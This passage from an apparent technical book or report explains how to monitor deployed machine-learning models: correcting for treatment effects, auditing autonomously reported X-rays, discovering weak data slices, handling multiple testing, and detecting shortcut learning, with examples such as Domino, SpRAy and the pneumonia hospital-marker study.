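The simplest remedy is to leave out the treated patients, whose outcomes no longer show what would have happened without treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that a hospital can check calibration this way, by testing whether about 40% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the event. It cannot use this method for overall measures such as AUROC, because the untreated patients are mostly low-risk.

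This requires one of two assumptions. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk would have done equally well without treatment. Analysts can relax this assumption by also matching patients on other recorded information. It fails if two patients have the same score but the doctor treats only the one who looks grey and sweaty, and nobody records how they look.

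The alternative assumption, constant selection bias, allows for such choices if their effect stays the same over time. Suppose that a group of patients has a predicted and actual risk of 40%, but the untreated ones have a risk of only 30% because doctors treat those who look worst. If the risk among the untreated later rises to 45% and the gap is still ten points, the risk for the whole group has risen to 55%. The figures for the untreated understate the group's risk but give the correct rise of 15 points. The assumption fails if doctors begin to rely more on their own judgement, for instance because they suspect that the score has got worse. When Feng and colleagues simulated this change alongside a real decline in the score, the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%.

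Doctors who trust the score too much can make a drop in accuracy harder to detect. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model became less accurate mainly for high-risk patients, the drop took much longer to detect, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated.

Feng and colleagues also applied the method to old records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, to simulate monitoring a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Patients counted as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The researchers trained the model on data up to May 2019 and began monitoring in December. The chart started to rise in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and how healthy they were, and the anaesthesia department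 had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The change in drug use could also have affected the "untreated" group, which included patients who had received one drug, so the alarm alone does not show that the model was at fault.

### Reweighting, randomising and the ethical limits

Reweighting can recover an overall error rate from untreated patients by letting each one stand in for similar patients who were treated. A patient who had a probability p of remaining untreated gets a weight of 1/p. Suppose the 100 flagged patients consist of two groups of 50:

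| Group | Untreated risk | Share treated | Patients left untreated | Events among them | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 60% | 90% | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Less ill | 20% | 50% | 25 | 5 | 2 |

Only eight of the 30 untreated patients, or 27%, have the event. The weighted total is 3 × 10 + 5 × 2 = 40 events per 100 patients, which matches the real untreated risk of 40%.

The method assumes that the hospital has recorded every factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome, which is doubtful for sepsis. Staff may respond faster to more obvious cases, as in the TREWS study. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* adds that they may also respond faster on better-staffed shifts. How obvious a case is and how well the shift is staffed both affect how patients fare, but an electronic record may not include either.

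Reweighting also assumes positivity, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of remaining untreated. If doctors treated all 50 severely ill patients, no weighting could estimate those patients' risk without treatment. Even if five were left untreated, one more event among those five would raise the estimate from 40% to 50%. In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues note that positivity is more likely to fail when the model is more accurate, because doctors have more reason to follow it. They also recommend a trial period after launch to learn how staff decide on treatment before monitoring begins.

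When a hospital randomises treatment, it sets the probabilities and so doesn't have to estimate the weights. Feng and colleagues simulated this for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians could either schedule a follow-up appointment after five days or discharge the patient without one. Randomisation sped up detection when the model had become worse at predicting outcomes for patients with an appointment, who were few in normal practice. It slowed detection when the decline affected predictions for patients without one, because randomisation made this group smaller. The choice of measure mattered more than randomisation. The fastest method that corrected for treatment checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any subgroup. It worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised treatment, though using ordinary records meant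 assuming that they contained the reasons for treatment.

Ethics limits what a hospital can randomise. It may be acceptable to randomise a follow-up appointment whose benefit is uncertain, but not to withhold antibiotics at random from patients whom doctors believe to be septic in order to check software. A milder option, which the 2022 paper mentions, is to randomise some patients to receive no recommendation from the model "when it is deemed ethical". Doctors would treat these patients on their own judgement, so the prediction could not influence the outcome, although treatment still would. Even this is hard to defend if trials have shown that the alerts save lives, but it is easier if the benefit is in doubt or the patient's risk is close to the threshold.

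### Random audits of X-rays that nobody reads

Treatment does not alter the true answer when a model describes what is already there, such as a shadow on a chest X-ray, but a person may never look at the image. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, examine a proposal to let AI report normal X-rays by itself and send only the rest to radiologists. UK rules currently prohibit this by requiring a person to sign off each report, but one product, from the company Oxipit, already has European approval for it.

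Hospitals normally find errors in radiology reports by comparing one reading with another. If no radiologist reads the X-rays that the AI calls normal, there is no second reading to compare with the AI's. A missed tumour might be discovered only when the patient returns with symptoms months later, and someone would then have to trace it back to the X-ray and report it. Nash and colleagues regard such reports as insufficient because staff report few of the problems that occur with medical devices. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI calls normal.

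The sample has to be large because the errors are rare. In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, AI tuned for this task caught more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28% to 67% of normal ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the AI catches 99% of those and clears half of the normal ones. It then reports 402 X-rays as normal and is wrong about two of them, or 0.5%. If radiologists reread a random 300 of these X-rays, they should find one or two errors, but they have a 22% chance of finding none. Even if they found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below 1%. To show that it was below 0.1%, they would have to reread about 3,000 and find no errors.

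*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses this problem by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose 10,000 normal reports contain 50 errors, and 40 of these are among the 1,000 reports on which the AI was least confident. Rereading 200 of those 1,000 and 100 of the other 9,000 would find about eight errors on average, compared with 1.5 in a simple random sample of 300. The team then has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size, because the raw count would greatly exaggerate the overall rate. It also has to keep rereading some of the confident reports to find the errors that the AI makes with high confidence.

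An audit also needs an agreed definition of "normal", but Nash and colleagues found no consensus on one. A healed rib fracture or the expected marks of an old operation might count as normal in one hospital and abnormal in another, so two careful radiologists could disagree about whether the AI had made a mistake. Mixing the audit X-rays into radiologists' ordinary work would also help, because people who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

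Reviewers can correct an image's label long after the event by rereading the image, which stays the same. They cannot correct the label for a sepsis score this way, because a patient's chart will not show for certain whether someone who received antibiotics would have gone into shock without them.

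## Finding the kinds of case on which a model fails

An accurate error rate for all patients can hide a slice, a group of cases that share a describable feature, on which the model does badly. Suppose a model is 95% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on a slice that makes up 2% of cases. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 500 errors, and 80 of them (16%) are among the 200 cases in the slice. The model is 95.7% accurate on the other cases, so the slice lowers overall accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Even if the model got every case in the slice wrong, its overall accuracy would be 93.8%.

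In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They built it to resemble one that 19 hospitals used. Its AUROC was 0.986 over 60,998 hospital stays, but 0.81 for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease.

If the records already contain the relevant feature, a team can compute accuracy for each group. Slice discovery is the search for groups of cases, called slices, that nobody has labelled and on which the model performs poorly. For example, *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays often make mistakes on patients without a chest drain. A drain is a treatment, so these patients are often still untreated. Records may not include whether an X-ray shows a drain, and a breakdown by age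 and sex would not reveal the problem.

### From logged errors to a monitored category

Take a car's camera system that sometimes misses bicycles. Slice discovery typically works as follows:

1. Collect errors from the logs, along with their true labels and a sample of cases the model got right. Without the correct cases, a team can't tell whether a feature is common among the errors or just common.
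2. Convert each case into a vector (a list of numbers), usually with a separate pretrained model, so that similar images have similar vectors.
3. Group the cases whose vectors are close together.
4. Describe each group in words, such as "bicycles partly hidden by a person".
5. Find fresh cases that match the description, whether or not the model got them right, and measure the error rate on them.
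6. If the rate is clearly higher than elsewhere, write a rule or train a small classifier to recognise the slice, and track its errors separately from then on.

The last step makes later monitoring much faster, because a jump in errors in a small group barely changes the overall error rate. Staff can also find such groups by hand, as Mayo Clinic's team did for its artery-outlining algorithm.

The choice of vector in step 2 limits which slices can be found. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) grouped the same chest X-rays with two pretrained models. The one trained on medical images and text produced four slices linked to lung disease, and the general-purpose one produced none. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes each X-ray by its pattern of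 fine and coarse detail. On almost every dataset from external hospitals, this method found a group on which the model did markedly worse, but such patterns are hard to put into words.

Step 5 is easy to skip because a good description can seem like a finding before it has been tested. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector failed. The researchers then tested 136 of the descriptions on a new sample of matching images. A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those images than on images of the object in general.

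| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. Both methods look for errors, so a group can contain the few failures from a category that the detector usually handles well. The students also disagreed with one another, and all three who saw the same group gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

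### Domino: grouping by appearance, label and prediction

Domino fits a set of slices so that each case has a high total value of

P(slice) · P(vector | slice) · [P(true label | slice) · P(prediction | slice)]^γ

summed over the slices. The first two factors group images that look alike. The part in brackets groups cases with the same kind of error, such as bicycles that the model called background. A larger γ gives more weight to the error and less to appearance.

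The vectors come from a model such as CLIP, which converts images and text into vectors that can be compared. Domino describes a slice by subtracting the average vector of its main class from the slice's own average vector, then picking the phrase that best matches the difference. For a slice of bicycles at night, the subtraction removes most of "bicycle" and leaves something close to "night".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested their method, Domino, on 1,235 models with known weak slices, meaning kinds of case on which a model does poorly. The tests used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the weak slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph tests where a misleading correlation caused the weakness, sorting cases by true label and prediction worked better than Domino.

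### CB-SLICE: grouping errors by concept

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model. This kind of model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake in the background", and then derives its answer from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, groups the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most determine which cases belong to it.

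To measure a concept's effect, the method sets the concept to absent and then to present, and records how far the model's answer moves each time:

effect = (1 − c) · change if absent + c · change if present

Here c is the model's own probability that the concept is present, so the filter can overlook concepts about which the model is confidently wrong. If the model is 99% sure of a concept that is not there, setting it to "present" changes almost nothing, and the large change from setting it to "absent" gets a weight of only 1%. The filter still improved results in the researchers' tests.

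They used four image datasets with known weaknesses. Precision@10 is the share of the ten most typical cases in a discovered slice that belong to the known one. Purity is the same share for the whole discovered slice. These are the results for one of the two ways of training the model:

| Dataset and task | Known weakness | Precision@10: CB-SLICE / Domino | Purity: CB-SLICE / Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
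| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | Birds on the other type's background | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
| CelebA: male or female | Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.53 |
| MetaShift: cat or dog | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.91 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.40 |
| MNIST-Sum: sum of two digits | 1 + 1 without its usual red colour, rare 2 + 2 | 1.00 / 0.41 | 0.95 / 0.02 |

CB-SLICE also did better than four other methods on most of these tests. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this is because it groups only errors, while the other methods also have to sort correct cases. But a group of only errors cannot show how often the model fails on that kind of case. For instance, the model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so a team would still need step 5 to learn how serious the weakness was.

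The bigger practical obstacle is that most deployed models have no concept layer. A team would have to train a concept bottleneck model, or build one on top of its existing network, and the slices would then describe the new model's errors. Someone also has to choose the concepts. Waterbirds came with 112 labels for parts of birds, but few hospitals have anything similar for their X-rays, and a slice caused by an unlisted concept would be hard to recognise.

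### GH-ESD: proposing a description and testing it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the usual order and begin with the description. Their method is for object detection, where one photograph may contain a car that the model found and a bicycle that it missed. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night". It also builds proposals from captions of sample images.
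2. A vision-language model looks at each object and answers whether the condition applies. Its relative preference for "yes" over "no" gives a score between 0 and 1.
3. The method sorts the objects with scores above 0.5 and moves a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line of error against score.
4. It accepts the description if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, meaning that errors become more common as the condition applies more clearly.

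Zhang and colleagues built a test set from over 12,000 images, including street scenes from the driving dataset KITTI. Three researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 weak slices for object detection, such as dumpsters mistaken for trucks. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these slices and to a similar set for image segmentation. GH-ESD reached a precision@10 of 0.73 on the detection slices, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which gives each object short tags and searches for combinations of tags on which the model performs poorly. Most of GH-ESD's performance came from the language model's general knowledge. Proposals based on that knowledge scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for proposals based on captions.

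GH-ESD's list was also far easier to review, with 102 descriptions compared with HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. Of GH-ESD's descriptions, 74% matched a known slice, and together they covered 90% of the known slices. For HiBug2, the figures were 36% and 71%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged these matches, and it had also proposed GH-ESD's descriptions.

The slope test is easy to pass by chance because a window may hold as few as five objects. If their scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and the detector misses only the last one, the slope is 2, ten times the threshold. Taking the steepest of many windows makes such chance results more likely. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation that had to be both strong and statistically significant. It identified the known slices about as well (an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slope test) and is the safer choice.

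They then used one slice, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to retrain a detector. Average precision for all bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images. The slice-based retraining also used a learning rate five times as high, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the slice.

### Slices that look bad by chance

Testing many slices produces false alarms, just as testing one chart every day does. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one false alarm is almost certain (*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, 2025), and real searches are much larger. Subbaswamy and colleagues used 91 patient features to define 34,716 slices, each based on one or two features. If the model were equally good on all of them, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 1,700.

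The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, as for daily tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of flagged slices that are flagged wrongly. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to groups of people. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/m) · α, and flags the first k groups. Suppose a team tests 100 slices with α at 5%, and the smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0014 and 0.003, with the rest much larger. The limits for these four are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.0015 and 0.002, so the procedure flags three slices. Bonferroni applies the limit of 0.0005 to every slice and flags one.

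Running the final test on separate data gives further protection. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, searched one part of each of five datasets for the slices with the lowest AUROC and tested the five worst on another part. Only one of the 25 slices passed. The slices contained 22 to 29 cases on average, barely more than the minimum of 20, because small groups produce extreme results most easily. When the researchers preferred larger slices with a better balance of positive and negative cases, 22 to 99 of the top 100 passed in each of the four larger datasets. None passed in the smallest dataset, which had 690 cases.

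Correction also shortens the list that people have to review. In the hospital data, an exhaustive search program flagged 748 slices, many of which contained largely the same patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues' faster method first finds the tenth of patients for whom the model does worst, then looks for short rules that describe them. It reported 13 slices after correction. A shorter list can miss more, though. In a simulation with one planted slice, the exhaustive search found it 95% of the time and the faster method 83%.

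### Rare slices

A rare slice may have too few cases for its high error rate to remain statistically significant after the correction. In the opening example, a team with 500 labelled cases would have about ten from the slice, four of them errors. If the slice's true error rate were 5%, four or more errors in ten cases would happen about once in 1,000 times. That would be convincing if the team had suspected the slice from the start, but the probability is above Bonferroni's limit for 100 slices. With 1,000 labelled cases, the team would have about 20 from the slice, eight of them errors. At a true error rate of 5%, the probability of eight or more errors is about three in a million, which is well below the limit for 100 slices but slightly above the limit for 34,716.

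Measuring the model's error rate on the slice takes even more data. To estimate a 40% error rate to within ten percentage points, a team needs about 92 cases from the slice, which means collecting about 4,600 cases overall. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that developers may have to make their studies large enough to give precise results for each subgroup.

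Grouping is also less stable when there are few examples of a kind of case. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to use radiology reports and scan data as well as images. In one test, the researchers trained a model on wrong labels for some frontal X-rays, and these made up 60 of the 300 test images. When the method used only the scan data, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. Results improved for every type of input when these X-rays made up 30% of the test images instead of 20%.

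### Tests with a known answer

Benchmark scoring requires a list of the true weak slices, the kinds of case on which the model fails, and a live system has no such list. Zhang and colleagues replaced every model error outside their defined slices with the correct answer. This makes scoring fair, but it removes the unexplained errors that would clutter a real log. The benchmark also contains only weaknesses that three experts could recognise.

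Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. Konforti and colleagues give Domino a precision@10 of 0.53 to 0.72 on Waterbirds, while Zhang and colleagues give it 1.00, a figure they took from earlier work. The scores possibly differ because Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare. A hospital's weak slices are likely to be rare too, so the lower scores may better indicate how Domino would perform there. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can create a false sense of security, because a model may be failing on slices the tool missed.

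### Pacemakers and enlarged hearts

Bissoto and colleagues applied a version of Domino to a model trained to detect enlarged hearts in real chest X-rays, with no planted weakness. They found slices in one set of X-rays and measured accuracy on another set of 22,281. Their version forms slices without using the true label, so a hospital could also use it to sort new X-rays that nobody has read. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 slices, but only from 0.80 to about 0.95 across groups based on recorded features such as age, sex and other findings. Differences in accuracy remained significant for 11 of the 15 slices after Bonferroni correction.

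Part of this wider range arises because the method groups cases partly by the model's own output. The worst slice consists almost entirely of X-rays that the model called positive, so its accuracy of 0.61 mostly reflects how often those calls were right. An earlier study by the same group, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), found a slice of 738 skin images with an accuracy of 5%. Only 17 of the images were true positives, so this slice may also have consisted mainly of positive calls, most of them false alarms.

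The same effect can make a description misleading. In one slice, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model caught only 10% of enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients for manual assessment. But the model caught 48% of enlarged hearts among all men and 47% among all severely obese patients, about the same as the 47% for all patients. Similar men whom the model called positive may have ended up in another slice. They do not report results for all men with a high body mass index, which a hospital would need before changing its procedures.

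One slice did lead to a change. When the researchers looked through the slice with the second-lowest accuracy, they noticed many pacemakers. They retrained the model to do better on that slice, without using any pacemaker labels, and then tested it on 200 X-rays that other researchers had labelled for pacemakers. Balanced accuracy (here averaged over positive and negative cases) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With only 200 images, the uncertainty in each figure is about as large as the gain. The starting figure of 70% was also no lower than the model's balanced accuracy on the whole test set, so the result shows that a discovered slice can guide retraining but does not confirm that pacemakers were a weakness. (Why a pacemaker might mislead the model is a question about how it reads images.)

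### Conditions that the logs do not contain

No grouping method can find a slice that has no examples in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that their method cannot discover that a model does badly on patients with HIV if the data include few or no such patients. Likewise, a robotaxi company that has never driven in snow cannot use these methods to find failures specific to snow.

Stress tests fill some of these gaps by deliberately creating the missing cases, with known answers. In the runway experiment, the added noise exposed a weakness that the clean images could not have revealed. A simulator can also vary one condition at a time, for example showing the same bicycle in daylight, at dusk and at night, which helps find the point where a detector begins to fail. Language models can help choose what to test, since GH-ESD's first step can propose "bicycle at night" before anyone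 has logged such a case.

Simulated snow may differ from real snow in ways that affect the model. A failure in simulation therefore still needs checking on real images, and a pass is weaker evidence than it seems. A stress test cannot show how often a condition will occur after deployment. For the patients with HIV, a hospital would do better to borrow labelled records from a clinic that treats many such patients.

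## What failures show about how a model reads its inputs

Slice discovery can show that a model often misjudges X-rays with pacemakers. To find out why, the team has to learn how the model reads its inputs, meaning which features determine its output. If the model relies on the wrong features, it is using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

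Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions and do arithmetic. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was following people's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

Models learn shortcuts because training rewards right answers without specifying how to reach them. If most pictures of water birds show water, a model can do well by recognising water, which may be easier than telling birds apart. Because this correlation also exists in nature, the shortcut will keep working after deployment except in unusual cases. Other correlations arise only from how somebody collected the data. If one photographer took all the pictures of water birds and signed them, a model could rely on the signature, which may disappear as soon as the model is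 deployed.

### Testing whether a model uses a cue

The inference from errors to a cue takes four steps:

1. Find a feature that the errors share.
2. Suppose that the model relies on it, and work out how the output should change without it.
3. Add, remove or alter that feature in a set of inputs, and leave everything else as it was.
4. Run the model on both versions and see whether the output changes as predicted.

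Without the last two steps, different explanations can fit the same errors equally well. For example, Bissoto and colleagues noticed pacemakers in a slice where a model often misjudged whether the heart was enlarged. Many people with pacemakers have heart disease, so the model may treat the device as a sign of an enlarged heart. But these patients may also be sicker and more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, which makes the heart's shadow look larger.

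Suppose that, among patients with hearts of normal size, the model wrongly reports an enlarged heart in 40 of 100 with a pacemaker and 15 of 100 without one. This gap could arise because the model relies on the pacemaker or because it responds to how the X-ray was taken. To test this, an engineer digitally removes the pacemakers from the 100 images that show one. The errors should fall towards 15 if the model relies on the pacemaker, but stay near 40 if it responds to how the X-ray was taken.

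Comparing existing images can also help, for example images of pacemaker patients who were standing. But there may be few of them, and these patients may differ in another way, such as being healthier. A clean edit avoids this problem. To check whether a smudge left by the editing is changing the output, the engineer can make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the image.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this test for models that classify text. In one task, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed possible cues, such as a negative word in the second sentence, and wrote each one as a short program that returns true or false. The researchers kept the cues that were associated with a label in two separate samples. A language model then rewrote sentences to remove each cue while preserving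 the meaning, and another checked the result. The effect of a cue is

Δp = (probability of the associated label after the edit) − (probability before)

averaged over all the pairs. If a model gives "contradiction" 80% before the edit and 60% after it, Δp is −20 percentage points. The researchers counted a cue as used if the average drop was more than three points and statistically significant.

Of ten cues in the training data, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. Both are small language models from before 2020. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. A model may therefore not depend on a pattern even if it is strong in the data, and a cue that one model uses may not matter in another.

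The test also passed a check on film reviews, where it should have found nothing because words of praise are part of the task. When the researchers removed such words but kept the sentiment, predictions hardly changed, and the test confirmed none of 13 candidate cues. The test's weak point is the rewriting, since 6 of 100 accepted edits in an audit did not keep the right label. Rewriting a sentence also changes more than one feature, and the researchers often removed several cues at once, so Δp can overstate the effect of any one cue.

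### The horse classifier that used a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known shortcut in image recognition. The paper compares a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method based on statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs in 20 categories. The network was much better overall, with a mean average precision of 72.1% compared with 60.0%, but the two seemed equally good on horses, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

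The researchers then made relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the older classifier they highlighted a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

The researchers confirmed the suspicion by editing the images. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier reported a horse. Nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the collection. The test photographs had them too, so the shortcut raised the classifier's score.

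### Spectral relevance analysis

Looking through thousands of relevance maps by hand is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which works as follows:

1. Make a relevance map for every image in a category.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another, and cluster the similar ones.
4. Inspect the clusters, especially any whose maps highlight an odd place.

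The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_i is the relevance of neuron i, and z_ij is what it contributed to neuron j in the next layer. If neuron j has a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1 from two neurons, those two neurons get relevances of 6 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the output score.

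A common measure of similarity between two maps h_a and h_b is exp(−‖h_a − h_b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge. A larger σ makes the similarity fall more slowly. Spectral clustering treats the maps as points in a network linked by these similarities, and estimates the number of clusters from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links.

SpRAy found four clusters in the older classifier's horse photographs. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The method also found a shortcut in the neural network that manual inspection had missed. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edges. In aeroplane pictures this padding was usually plain blue sky, and the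 network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

SpRAy works less well when the shortcut is complex or when few images lack it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested it on small, deliberately difficult datasets. In some of them, only ten of the 500 images in each class broke the link between the shortcut and the label. A hospital could easily face similar numbers with a rare device or a new scanner.

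Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, make the clusters easier to interpret. They compare relevance maps from three models: the one under audit, one trained to predict a suspected attribute such as a person's sex, and one trained on data balanced for that attribute. They look for regions where the audited model's map resembles the attribute model's, after allowing for the balanced model's. They treat these regions as evidence of a shortcut and cluster the images by them. Some clusters had much higher error rates than others, so people could use the clusters to find the images most in need of checking. Unlike SpRAy, this method requires the auditor to suspect the right attribute first.

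### The pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Shortcuts also occur in medical models. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. The published version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reports an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

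About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-ray, gave an AUROC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where that ranking can't help, the joint model had an AUROC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as models trained on one hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). The joint model's high combined AUROC therefore came mostly from telling the hospitals apart.

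To test this explanation, the researchers intervened on the training data. They built five training groups of 20,000 patients each, all with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
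| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did at the original hospitals. Its results in Indiana got worse, if anything, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each Indiana result is uncertain by about 0.09 to 0.10 in either direction.

The experiment does not establish which image feature identified the hospital. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient. But in NIH images, an average of 36 out of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. This suggests differences across the whole image, perhaps from processing or compression. Both cues are consistent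 with the results, and the researchers would have had to edit the images to separate their effects.

The model must have detected some signs of illness as well as hospital-specific markers, because it still had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, where recognising Mount Sinai or NIH could not help. Later accounts often simplify the finding. Delzer and Bender, for example, write that the model relied on hospital-specific markers rather than on the state of the lungs.

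Testing at a single hospital would not have ruled out the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% versus 33%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

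### Detecting Alzheimer's disease from silence

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for detecting Alzheimer's from speech. More than 500 papers had cited the corpus, in which people with and without the disease describe a picture. The researchers trained a speech model on the full recordings and got 97.2% accuracy, far above the 78% to 81% they got on other datasets.

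The researchers then cut out all the speech and joined the silent parts together. The model's accuracy on these was 98.9%. A model trained only on the participants' voices also identified who had the disease from the interviewer's voice, with 83.1% accuracy. The most likely explanation is that recording conditions, such as background noise, differed between patients and healthy volunteers.

Removing steady background noise and evening out the volume tested this. The table gives the accuracy before and after, with Mandarin recordings of the same picture task for comparison:

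| Recordings | Pitt corpus: before / after | Mandarin: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Full recording | 97.2% / 82% | 81% / 80.7% |
| Participant's speech only | 90.3% / 77.4% | 73.5% / 74.8% |
| Silence only | 98.9% / 63.1% | 57.3% / 58.8% |

The Mandarin results make the test convincing. If the clean-up had damaged useful speech, accuracy should have fallen there too, but it hardly changed. Accuracy on silence was still 63.1% after the clean-up, so some traces of the recording conditions may have remained. On two challenge datasets drawn from the same corpus, which had already gone through noise removal, accuracy on silence alone was only 56.7% and 61.3%.

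### UNBOX: describing a classifier from its output probabilities

Relevance maps require access to the model's internal workings, which a hospital or carmaker that rents a model may not have. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, developed a method that needs only the probabilities the classifier returns. To find out what drives it towards one class, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a general description, such as "a picture of a bird".
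2. Turn the description into an image with an image generator, and give the image to the classifier.
3. Compare the probability of the chosen class with its recent average, to see whether the last change of wording helped.
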